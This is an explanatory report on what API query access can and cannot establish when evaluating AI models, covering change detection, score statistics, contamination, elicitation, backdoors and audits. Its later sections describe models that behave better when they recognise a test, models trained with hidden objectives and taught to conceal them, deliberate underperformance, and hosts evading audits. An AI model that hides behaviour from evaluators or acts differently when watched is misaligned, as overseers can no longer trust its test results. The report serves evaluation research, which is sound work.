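This is very cheap with APIs that return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the logarithms of the probabilities. These vary slightly from request to request, so they average them over many requests and compare the averages from two periods. They tried the method on five small open models and 290 altered versions of them, some changed by a single step of extra training. The last column of the table gives the probability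 that a method scores a changed model as more different than an unchanged one; guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Prompts sent each hour | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices | Probability of telling changed from unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 100 | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao's test | 25 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 1 | $0.14 | 0.92 |

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three were on open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and two on Microsoft's four, including one on GPT-4o. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. So for most of the 37, nobody outside the companies knows what changed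 or whether it affected the quality of the answers.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes their method for detecting a changed model without them. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and either may come out. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie. To find such prompts, the evaluator sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The evaluator samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then checks the endpoint with three requests per prompt, 15 in all.

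A repeated token on one tied prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed, because an unchanged model with an even tie gives the same token three times in a row in a quarter of all checks. It would do so on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand, whereas a model that had lost all its ties would do so every time. Checking hourly would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao's test cost $67 a year and did almost as well.

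In a trial that checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, eight changed and did not change back. The reason for one of these changes is in the provider's changelog. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Neither of these cheap methods works on GPT-6 Astra, because its API offers no token probabilities or temperature setting and hides its reasoning. The tied-prompt method also failed on two open-weight OpenAI models that Amazon hosts, because their reasoning was hidden. An evaluator could instead ask Astra Fang's questions on the first day of a test and again on the last, using the first answers as the reference. This would probably catch a switch to another model, at a cost of a few dollars. It would probably miss a small update, since Fang and colleagues chose questions whose answers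 stay the same when a host changes how it runs the model.

All of these tests would miss rare faults. While Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, an evaluator who sent 200 separate requests would have had a 20% chance of seeing no affected answer and would have received fewer than two on average.

### When the developer recognises the test

All of these methods assume that the endpoint treats the evaluator's requests like anyone else's. A host that recognised the audit could send the evaluator's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a substitute. The test would then compare the genuine model with itself, and its power would fall to its false-alarm rate however many requests the evaluator sent. If the host instead recognised only half of the audit's requests, and diverted 10% of all the requests it didn't recognise, 5% of the audit's requests would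 reach the substitute. In one of Mei's settings, with short answers from Gemma, that would cut the test's power from 0.89 to 0.29.

The cheapest tests are the easiest to recognise, because few customers send the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a host could answer such requests consistently while changing everything else, or store old probabilities and return them. It could also refuse very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The researchers don't claim that OpenAI did this to stop monitoring. Zhu and colleagues use everyday prompts, which are much harder to recognise, but they haven't tested their method against a host that knows how it works. Fang and colleagues reuse their questions between audits but can replace them. They concede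 that their method isn't secure against a host that recognises every question.

The developer knows which account belongs to a government evaluator, so it could serve that account a different model without having to recognise the prompts. The evaluator could send the same prompts from an ordinary customer's account and run Gao's test on the two sets of answers. This needs no reference copy, because it checks only whether both accounts get the same model. Different safeguards on the two accounts would also cause a mismatch, so the evaluator would have to use settings and prompts that the filters don't affect. The two sets of answers would still match if the developer served both accounts the same wrong model.

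## What query results can establish

If an evaluator accepts the developer's word about which model is behind an endpoint, a well-run test can measure how well the served system performs. The result applies to that system on the dates of the test, with the harness and questions used, and the evaluator can calculate its margin of error. For example, the best score on DualChem is about 67% on 600 questions. An evaluator can report that the named system answered about 67% of these questions correctly under the recorded settings, and that it would probably score between 63% and 71% on similar questions.

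### The margin of error of one score

That range comes from the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of questions each time:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For DualChem, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33/600), or 1.92 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.8 points, either side of the score. Because *n* is under the square root, halving this margin takes four times as many questions, or 2,400.

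*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. It also warns against running statistical tests on raw scores from an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers, because the standard error doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge accepts every right answer and 15% of the wrong ones, a system with a true accuracy of 67% scores about 72%. Adding questions shrinks the standard error but doesn't remove the five-point gap.

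### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

The 3.8 points describe the uncertainty about the system's accuracy on chemistry questions like those in DualChem. An evaluator may instead want to know how well the system does on exactly these 600 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy."

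Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the system may answer the same question differently next time. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. If the evaluator asks each of *n* questions *k* times, the squared standard errors are:

benchmark accuracy: W/(nk)

generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nk)

*W* measures how inconsistent the system is on a single question. It is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the system's chance of getting question *i* right. *B* is the variance of *pᵢ* across questions.

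Suppose a system always gets 300 of the 600 questions right, always gets 96 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 204. Its accuracy is 67%, *W* is 0.085 and *B* is 0.136.

| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.3 points | ±3.8 points |
| 5 | ±1.0 | ±3.1 |
| 20 | ±0.5 | ±3.0 |

Repeating the same questions soon stops improving the estimate of generalized accuracy. Asking 600 questions five times each takes 3,000 requests. Asking 3,000 different questions once each would take the same number and cut the margin of error to 1.7 points. But chemists would have to write the extra 2,400 questions, and the developer's servers would receive all of them.

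AI 800-3 also proposes a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how able each system is and how difficult each question is. In a common form of this model, the chance *p* of a right answer follows from:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A system with an ability of 0.7 has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 43% chance at difficulty 1, and an 85% chance at difficulty −1. The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, which lets the evaluator estimate how the system would do on questions outside the benchmark.

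Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models through APIs. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The intervals were widest with simple averaging, narrower with averaging over repeated attempts, and narrowest with the mixed model. NIST also notes that two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a reader has to know which one a ranking uses.

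The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data. One assumption is hard to check by any method because there is no list of all chemistry questions to sample from. In practice, "similar questions" therefore means questions that the same experts might have written for the same purpose.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose system A gets 402 of the 600 questions right (67%) and system B gets 378 (63%). If the evaluator treats the scores as two separate samples, the gap of 4 points has a margin of 5.4 points, so chance could explain it. But both systems answered the same questions, and a question that both got right, or both got wrong, doesn't help to decide which is better. If *b* is the number that only A got right and *c* the number that only B got right, then:

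standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

If the systems disagree on 100 questions, 62 in A's favour and 38 in B's, the margin of error falls to about 3.3 points, and A is probably better. If they disagree on 200, 112 in A's favour and 88 in B's, the margin is 4.6 points and the gap could still be due to chance. Pairing helps most when the two systems fail on mostly the same questions, as two versions of one model often do. A paired analysis might help to rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on PortBench, where CAISI's scores were too close to separate them.

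*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a comparison of two models on tests of mathematics, Python programming and grade-school arithmetic in several languages. Other researchers need the result for each question to run a paired analysis, but many reports publish only the totals.

### What NIST and its partners ask evaluators to report

CAISI has written draft guidance on this, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and a July guide from an international group that includes the United States still cites the draft.

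In the draft, CAISI advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise a score beyond its intended scope (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the practices one by one, including documenting the test's settings, considering whether to publish results for each question, and releasing transcripts, which CAISI treats as an emerging practice. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions separate reporting rules for models that evaluators access through an API.

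The July guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on the NIST draft and deals with such models more directly. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network asks evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, any known serving details, the reasoning effort, whether the safeguards were on, and the exact version of the test code. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), also asks for the system's settings and the limits on interpreting the result.

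The network suggests that, before the full test, an evaluator check the endpoint by running a few items, comparing the results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and investigating any large difference. This can reveal a broken setup. But if the developer had exaggerated its score, an evaluator with a working setup would waste time looking for a fault.

### Successes and failures

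A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a system produces a working attack on a piece of software, that shows it can do so, however little the evaluator knows about the model behind the endpoint. The evaluator only has to rule out false successes, in which the system guesses a multiple-choice answer, repeats a leaked solution, or exploits a fault in the test, for instance by deleting the checks that its program fails. Evaluators look for these by reading the transcripts.

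One success doesn't show that a system is dependable. The Princeton researchers ran 14 frontier models on agent tasks, five times per task, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. This inconsistency matters more to a hospital, which needs a system that works nearly every time, than to an attacker, who can try again. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

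A model can fail a task for many reasons besides lack of ability. A filter may have blocked the task, the token budget may have run out, or the prompt may have confused the model. An evaluator who had tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only at low effort with the Standard harness would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't play most of the games.

Evaluators therefore try different prompts, tools and settings to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If they tune these on the same questions they report, they select lucky results. As a rule of thumb, the International Network recommends exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, evaluators have to give up some precision to set aside questions for tuning. With DualChem, 120 to 180 questions would be left for the final score, and the margin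 of error at 67% would grow from 3.8 points to between 7 and 8.

A failure after weeks of skilled elicitation is stronger evidence that a model can't do a task than a failure on the first try, but it still shows only that the evaluators didn't find a method that worked in the time they had.

### Behaviour that never appears in the test

Sometimes an evaluator hopes to see nothing, for example when testing whether a system ever gives out instructions for a nerve agent. Suppose the system does it with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* independent trials without a single occurrence is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

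(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator runs n independent trials and never sees a behaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 1,000. A system at that rate would produce the behaviour about 3,000 times in a million uses, but the evaluator would have a 5% chance of seeing none in the test. A system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 37% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that.

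The evaluator would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. At an assumed cent per trial, that would cost $30,000. If each trial were an agent task at an assumed $5, it would cost $15 million, more than CAISI's annual allocation.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A count of failures doesn't measure how likely each prompt is to cause one. One dangerous request may get a harmful answer once in 50 tries, and another once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to predict how a model will respond to many more prompts. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

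Researchers have found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Each time the number of prompts goes up tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by roughly the same factor. In the invented figures below, that factor is 1.5.

| Number of prompts | Negative natural logarithm | Typical highest elicitation probability |
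|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 prompts would have seen none that worked more than about 1% of the time, but 100,000 prompts would probably include one that worked in about one try out of eight. Jones and colleagues took logarithms twice so that the points fall roughly on a straight line, then fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

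To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude, trained to be helpful without refusing, write requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. In absolute terms, the average error stayed below 2 percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

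Researchers have also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer if each prompt is sent once. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. This chance can be high even if each prompt rarely produces a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Most of these experiments read probabilities directly from the model, which an evaluator using Astra's API can't do. In a smaller experiment that required only query access, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each question 100 times and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would pass 50% were right 75% of the time.

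Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 requests, and it usually misses the rarest behaviour. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will produce none in 100 tries about 90% of the time. When fewer than ten prompts had produced a harmful answer, the researchers raised the number of answers per prompt to 500. If none appears in those either, the evaluator has no trend to extend and can rely only on the 3/n bound.

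### What these calculations assume

| Inference | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A score and its margin | The questions are independent examples of the kind the claim covers, the grading is correct, and the system stayed the same during the run |
| A gap between two models | Both answered the same questions under comparable conditions, and neither system changed during the test |
| The 3/n bound | The trials are independent, a trial carries the same risk as a real use, and the system hasn't changed since |
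| Jones's forecast | The test prompts resemble the real ones, the trend continues beyond the sample, and the system hasn't changed since |

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and never sees the behaviour in all 1,000 trials. If the behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the evaluator has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on its rate is about 14%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. The same applies to a benchmark in which ten questions share one passage of text, since a system that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong.

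The upper bound on the failure rate also holds only if the system stays the same. If the developer changed it halfway through 1,000 trials without a failure, only the last 500 apply to the current version, and the bound doubles to 6 in 1,000. An evaluator can reduce this risk by finishing quickly and repeating a few questions at the end, but neither step would detect a change made the following week.

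Finally, the system has to behave in use as it does in the test. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts are when real users ask different things. They point out that attackers adapt their prompts to the model. The model may also detect a test and respond more cautiously, in which case 1,000 clean trials put an upper limit only on its failure rate when it detects a test.

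## What query results cannot establish

Even if an evaluator records every setting, asks enough questions and reports the margin of error correctly, the model's answers don't establish whether it saw the test in training. They also don't show how much better the model could do with skilled prompting or further training, whether some untried input would make it do something dangerous, or why it answered as it did. More queries reduce some of these uncertainties but don't eliminate any of them.

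### Whether the model trained on the test

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) showed how to detect some kinds of contamination without seeing the training data. Most benchmarks list their questions in no particular order, so a model that has never seen the list should not systematically favor the published order. A model trained on the benchmark's file may have learned the order of the questions, and will then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

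In the simplest version, the evaluator joins the questions into one text in their published order and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens. The evaluator then repeats this for many random shuffles of the questions. If the model has never seen the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the results, so with 99 shuffles it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. Lowering that chance to one in a million would take nearly a million shuffles, each of which requires running the model over the whole benchmark.

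To save computation, Oren and colleagues cut the benchmark into 50 pieces and shuffle the questions only within each piece. For every piece they calculate:

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

If the model hasn't seen the benchmark, the 50 values of *s* scatter around zero. Suppose they average 4, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average is 10/√50, or 1.4, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero. An average at least that high would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

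The researchers tried this on a small model that they trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten known benchmarks. They cut each benchmark to about 1,000 questions and included it between 1 and 100 times, so that benchmark text made up about a thousandth of the training text. The test detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. The researchers found little evidence of widespread contamination in four popular open models.

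The test can also raise false alarms. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of language models across many languages, ran it on open 7-billion-parameter models and flagged all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, which asks several questions about each passage. If its file lists those questions together, a model might prefer that order without ever having seen the file. Oren and colleagues warn that such preferences can arise, for example when two near-identical questions are next to each other.

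The main obstacle to running the order test on closed models is access to token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra returns none, so nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on it. The 19 older OpenAI endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored did return some, but their monitoring needed only the probabilities of a single token that the model wrote. The order test needs the probability of every token in the evaluator's own text, and an API that returns probabilities only for the model's answers can't supply that. Anyone with the weights can compute these probabilities, so in practice the method is mostly useful for open-weight models.

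Oren and colleagues' test, which looks for signs that a model has memorized the order of a benchmark's questions, would also miss the kind of leak that an API test can cause. If a developer trained on logged test questions, each would be in a separate conversation, probably mixed in with millions of others, so the model could learn the questions without learning their order. Training on rewritten versions of the questions would not reveal the order either. Oren and colleagues assume that contamination happens by accident, when a benchmark slips past a filter. They concede that a developer could hide a copy so well that even someone with the weights would struggle to find it.

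An evaluator of a closed model has to rely on indirect signs that test questions were in the training data, such as a lower score on fresh questions than on old ones, or a detail like the ARC colour code in Gemini's reasoning. Access to the training data would help more than access to the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists "controlled querying of datasets" among the things a developer could offer. This would let an evaluator check whether a question appears in the data without browsing it, although the search might still miss close variants.

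### How capable the model could be

A test score is a lower limit on a model's ability, because a better prompt might have produced a higher score. Nobody can try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe.

The simplest reason for a low score is that the model refuses to answer. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated how dangerous an attacker could make it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained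 version did better than human experts.

Retraining also gave fairly strong evidence of the limits of gpt-oss's ability, because Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They built a dataset to teach the model to find errors in laboratory protocols, and it still did worse than experts. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't help on the two biology tests where they tried it. Overall, the retrained model performed worse than OpenAI's o3.

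An evaluator can get past refusals without the weights. The developer can provide a version trained to be helpful without refusing, and switch off the classifiers around it, as developers or their hosts did for CAISI. Charnock and colleagues still count this as query-only access. But the evaluator then depends on the developer for this version, and can't check that it is as capable as the one with safeguards.

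Prompting is less effective at recovering knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to erase particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They targeted the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They then tried to recover the knowledge from each model by searching for a prompt that would bring it back, and by tampering with the model's weights or internal activity.

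| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | With the best prompt attack | With the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random Misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
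| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Across the eight methods, the average score was 28% after unlearning, 32% with the best prompt attack and 61% with the best tampering attack. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that most of these models could do little better than guess, yet as few as 16 steps of retraining could undo the unlearning. Only Tamper Attack Resistance held up, but it damaged the model's ability to write fluently. On the original model, whose knowledge was not hidden, the best prompt did slightly better than the best tampering.

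If anything, the comparison overstates how well prompting works. Two of the five prompt attacks choose their words using gradients computed from the weights, so an evaluator with only an endpoint would have had fewer methods to try. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had already reported that retraining on a small number of good examples often recovers abilities that are very hard to reach with prompts.

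Che and colleagues give two reasons why tampering tests might matter even for a closed model, whose weights an attacker can't change through queries. Someone could steal the weights. Also, in their experiments, models that were easy to tamper with tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks too, and retraining usually recovered more than the best prompt did. An evaluator could therefore use retraining as a cautious estimate of what better prompts might later achieve. The evidence comes from small models, though, and from knowledge that researchers had removed on purpose, so the 29-point gap on Llama 3 could be larger or smaller on GPT-6 Astra.

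Time also limits what evaluators can learn from queries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can seldom design a new one or repeat one that went wrong.

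### Behaviour that no query triggered

The 3/n bound is an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs on prompts like those in the test, but it gives no protection against someone who knows the exact input that triggers the behaviour. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that queries alone can't always find one.

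The proof concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject". It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. The company signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge a signature without the secret key.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a check to an ordinary classifier. The modified classifier treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker has chosen. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. If the classifier screens loan applications, the attacker can use a secret key to make small changes to any application so that it carries a valid signature and gets approved. To anyone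 without the key, the classifier appears to behave as it did before.

By the theorem, no efficient algorithm limited to querying the classifier can tell the modified version from the original, except with negligible probability. "Efficient" excludes algorithms that would take an astronomically long time. Suppose that only one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit signatures is valid for a given message, and that guessing is the only way to find it. An evaluator making a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than a one in 10⁵¹ chance of finding it.

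The theorem's main assumption is that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that there are, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the finished classifier and that the evaluator sees only its answers. The construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from an evaluator who has the weights, though the check might still be hard to find in a large network. An evaluator who found it would learn only the public key and couldn't use the backdoor.

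A language model isn't a classifier of this kind, but its prompts are long enough to contain a signature. A developer, or an employee acting alone, could check for one without altering the model, by adding a few lines of code to the software that handles each request before the model does. This isn't evidence that anyone has done so, but no number of clean answers can rule it out.

NIST's fingerprint tests have the same weakness. A company could put a signature check in its matching library, and the library would score as well as one without the check. But NIST would have the file, so it or someone else could disassemble the machine code later if there were reason for suspicion.

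### When the model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently in a test without any planted trigger, because the test looks artificial. For example, most customers' requests don't resemble a scenario in which an AI system happens to learn that its company is about to shut it down and finds the server password in the next email.

If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the effect on the 3/n bound can be large. Let *q* be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, and assume that it never misbehaves in those trials. If it misbehaves at rate *p* in the others, the rate across the whole test is (1 − q)p. After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on *p* is then:

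p ≈ 3/(n(1 − q))

| Share of 1,000 clean trials in which the model recognises the test | Upper bound on the rate in unrecognised use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |

An evaluator would need to know *q* to use the formula, and queries give only a rough idea of it. The usual evidence is the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes remarks that a scenario seems artificial. But OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of their models' reasoning from ordinary customers, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down, so counting the remarks gives only a minimum. *q* also depends on the test, since a contrived drama is probably easier to recognise than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so a rate from one benchmark wouldn't apply to another.

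Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues, who cite this case, suggest that full transcripts of the developer's own tests would help outsiders tell whether a model was behaving well or had recognised the tests, and that access to the raw reasoning would help explain an unexpectedly weak performance.

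### Why the model answered as it did

Suppose a model refuses a question about making a pesticide, but answers when the evaluator changes "pesticide" to "fertiliser". The word mattered, but the reason is unclear. A classifier on the developer's server might have blocked the first request, or the model's own training might have made it refuse. Earlier requests from the same account might also have made the filters stricter. Each explanation implies different behaviour on other questions and calls for a different fix.

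*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes why explanations from queries often mislead. Changing one part of an input at a time and watching the output doesn't reliably identify what caused the answer. Asking the model is also unreliable, because the reasons language models give for their decisions often don't match how they reached them. A developer who knows the evaluator's tests can also correct the answers to those tests without fixing the faulty reasoning.

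Their example of a better method concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator might worry that a model answers differently when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With queries, the evaluator can try a few hundred examples and find no difference, but the next one might show it. With access to the model's internal activity, the evaluator could train a small program to guess the user's politics from it. If the program can't do better than chance, the model probably doesn't keep track of the user's politics, which would be evidence about many conversations the evaluator never tried. But the program might also fail because it is too crude to find information that is there.

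The reason for a decision sometimes matters as much as the decision. In the European Union, for example, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. If an auditor inferred the explanation from query results, it might be wrong, and nobody outside the developer could tell.

### Testing what each kind of access adds

If access to a model's insides is useful, evaluators who have it should find hidden behaviour more often than those who don't. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, trainers gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and three of the four teams that searched for it found it. Four teams are too few to compare kinds of access with any confidence, and people who know the answer can't repeat the search.

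*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as necessary. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour in two ways, one of which concealed it better.

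The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Needs the model's internal activity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
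| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all queried the target model. In each, a second language model generated varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat, because the investigator used them too rarely or too cautiously.

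Some white-box tools helped on the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate barely changed. With the stronger concealment training, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, partly because the tools gave it false leads. Steering a target towards honesty, for example, often made it confess to faults it didn't have.

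One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It found the behaviour in 8 runs with a white-box tool that breaks the model's activity into features people can label, because the features pointed to AI regulation and the investigator then asked about it. With two of the query-based tools, it found the behaviour in 15. For the behaviour that favoured Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, but having the target write users' messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

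These results are good evidence that skilled querying can beat today's tools for reading a model's activity, at least when a small model does the investigating. They don't show that an ordinary endpoint is enough. To continue raw text or have the target write a user's message, the investigator had to control the formatting around the conversation, which a chat API normally adds itself. CAISI asked for this kind of access when it looked for a company to host open-weight models. AuditBench also didn't let the investigator retrain the target, the white-box method that made the largest difference in Che's experiments.

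Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the investigator had ten guesses and found the behaviour in an average of 22.2% of searches across tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work in which query access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

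### The dispute over how much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit with only query access isn't rigorous enough for high-stakes oversight. They argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system's behaviour on other inputs. Queries also test the model and its filters together, so an auditor who finds a fault can't easily trace it to its source. With white-box access, the auditor can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, retrain the model to look for dormant abilities, and study what information it uses. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

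Casper and colleagues worry about weak audits as well as missing ones. A clean report from an auditor who could only send queries might persuade the public that a system is safe, and developers would then have little reason to offer more access. Google, by contrast, told the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

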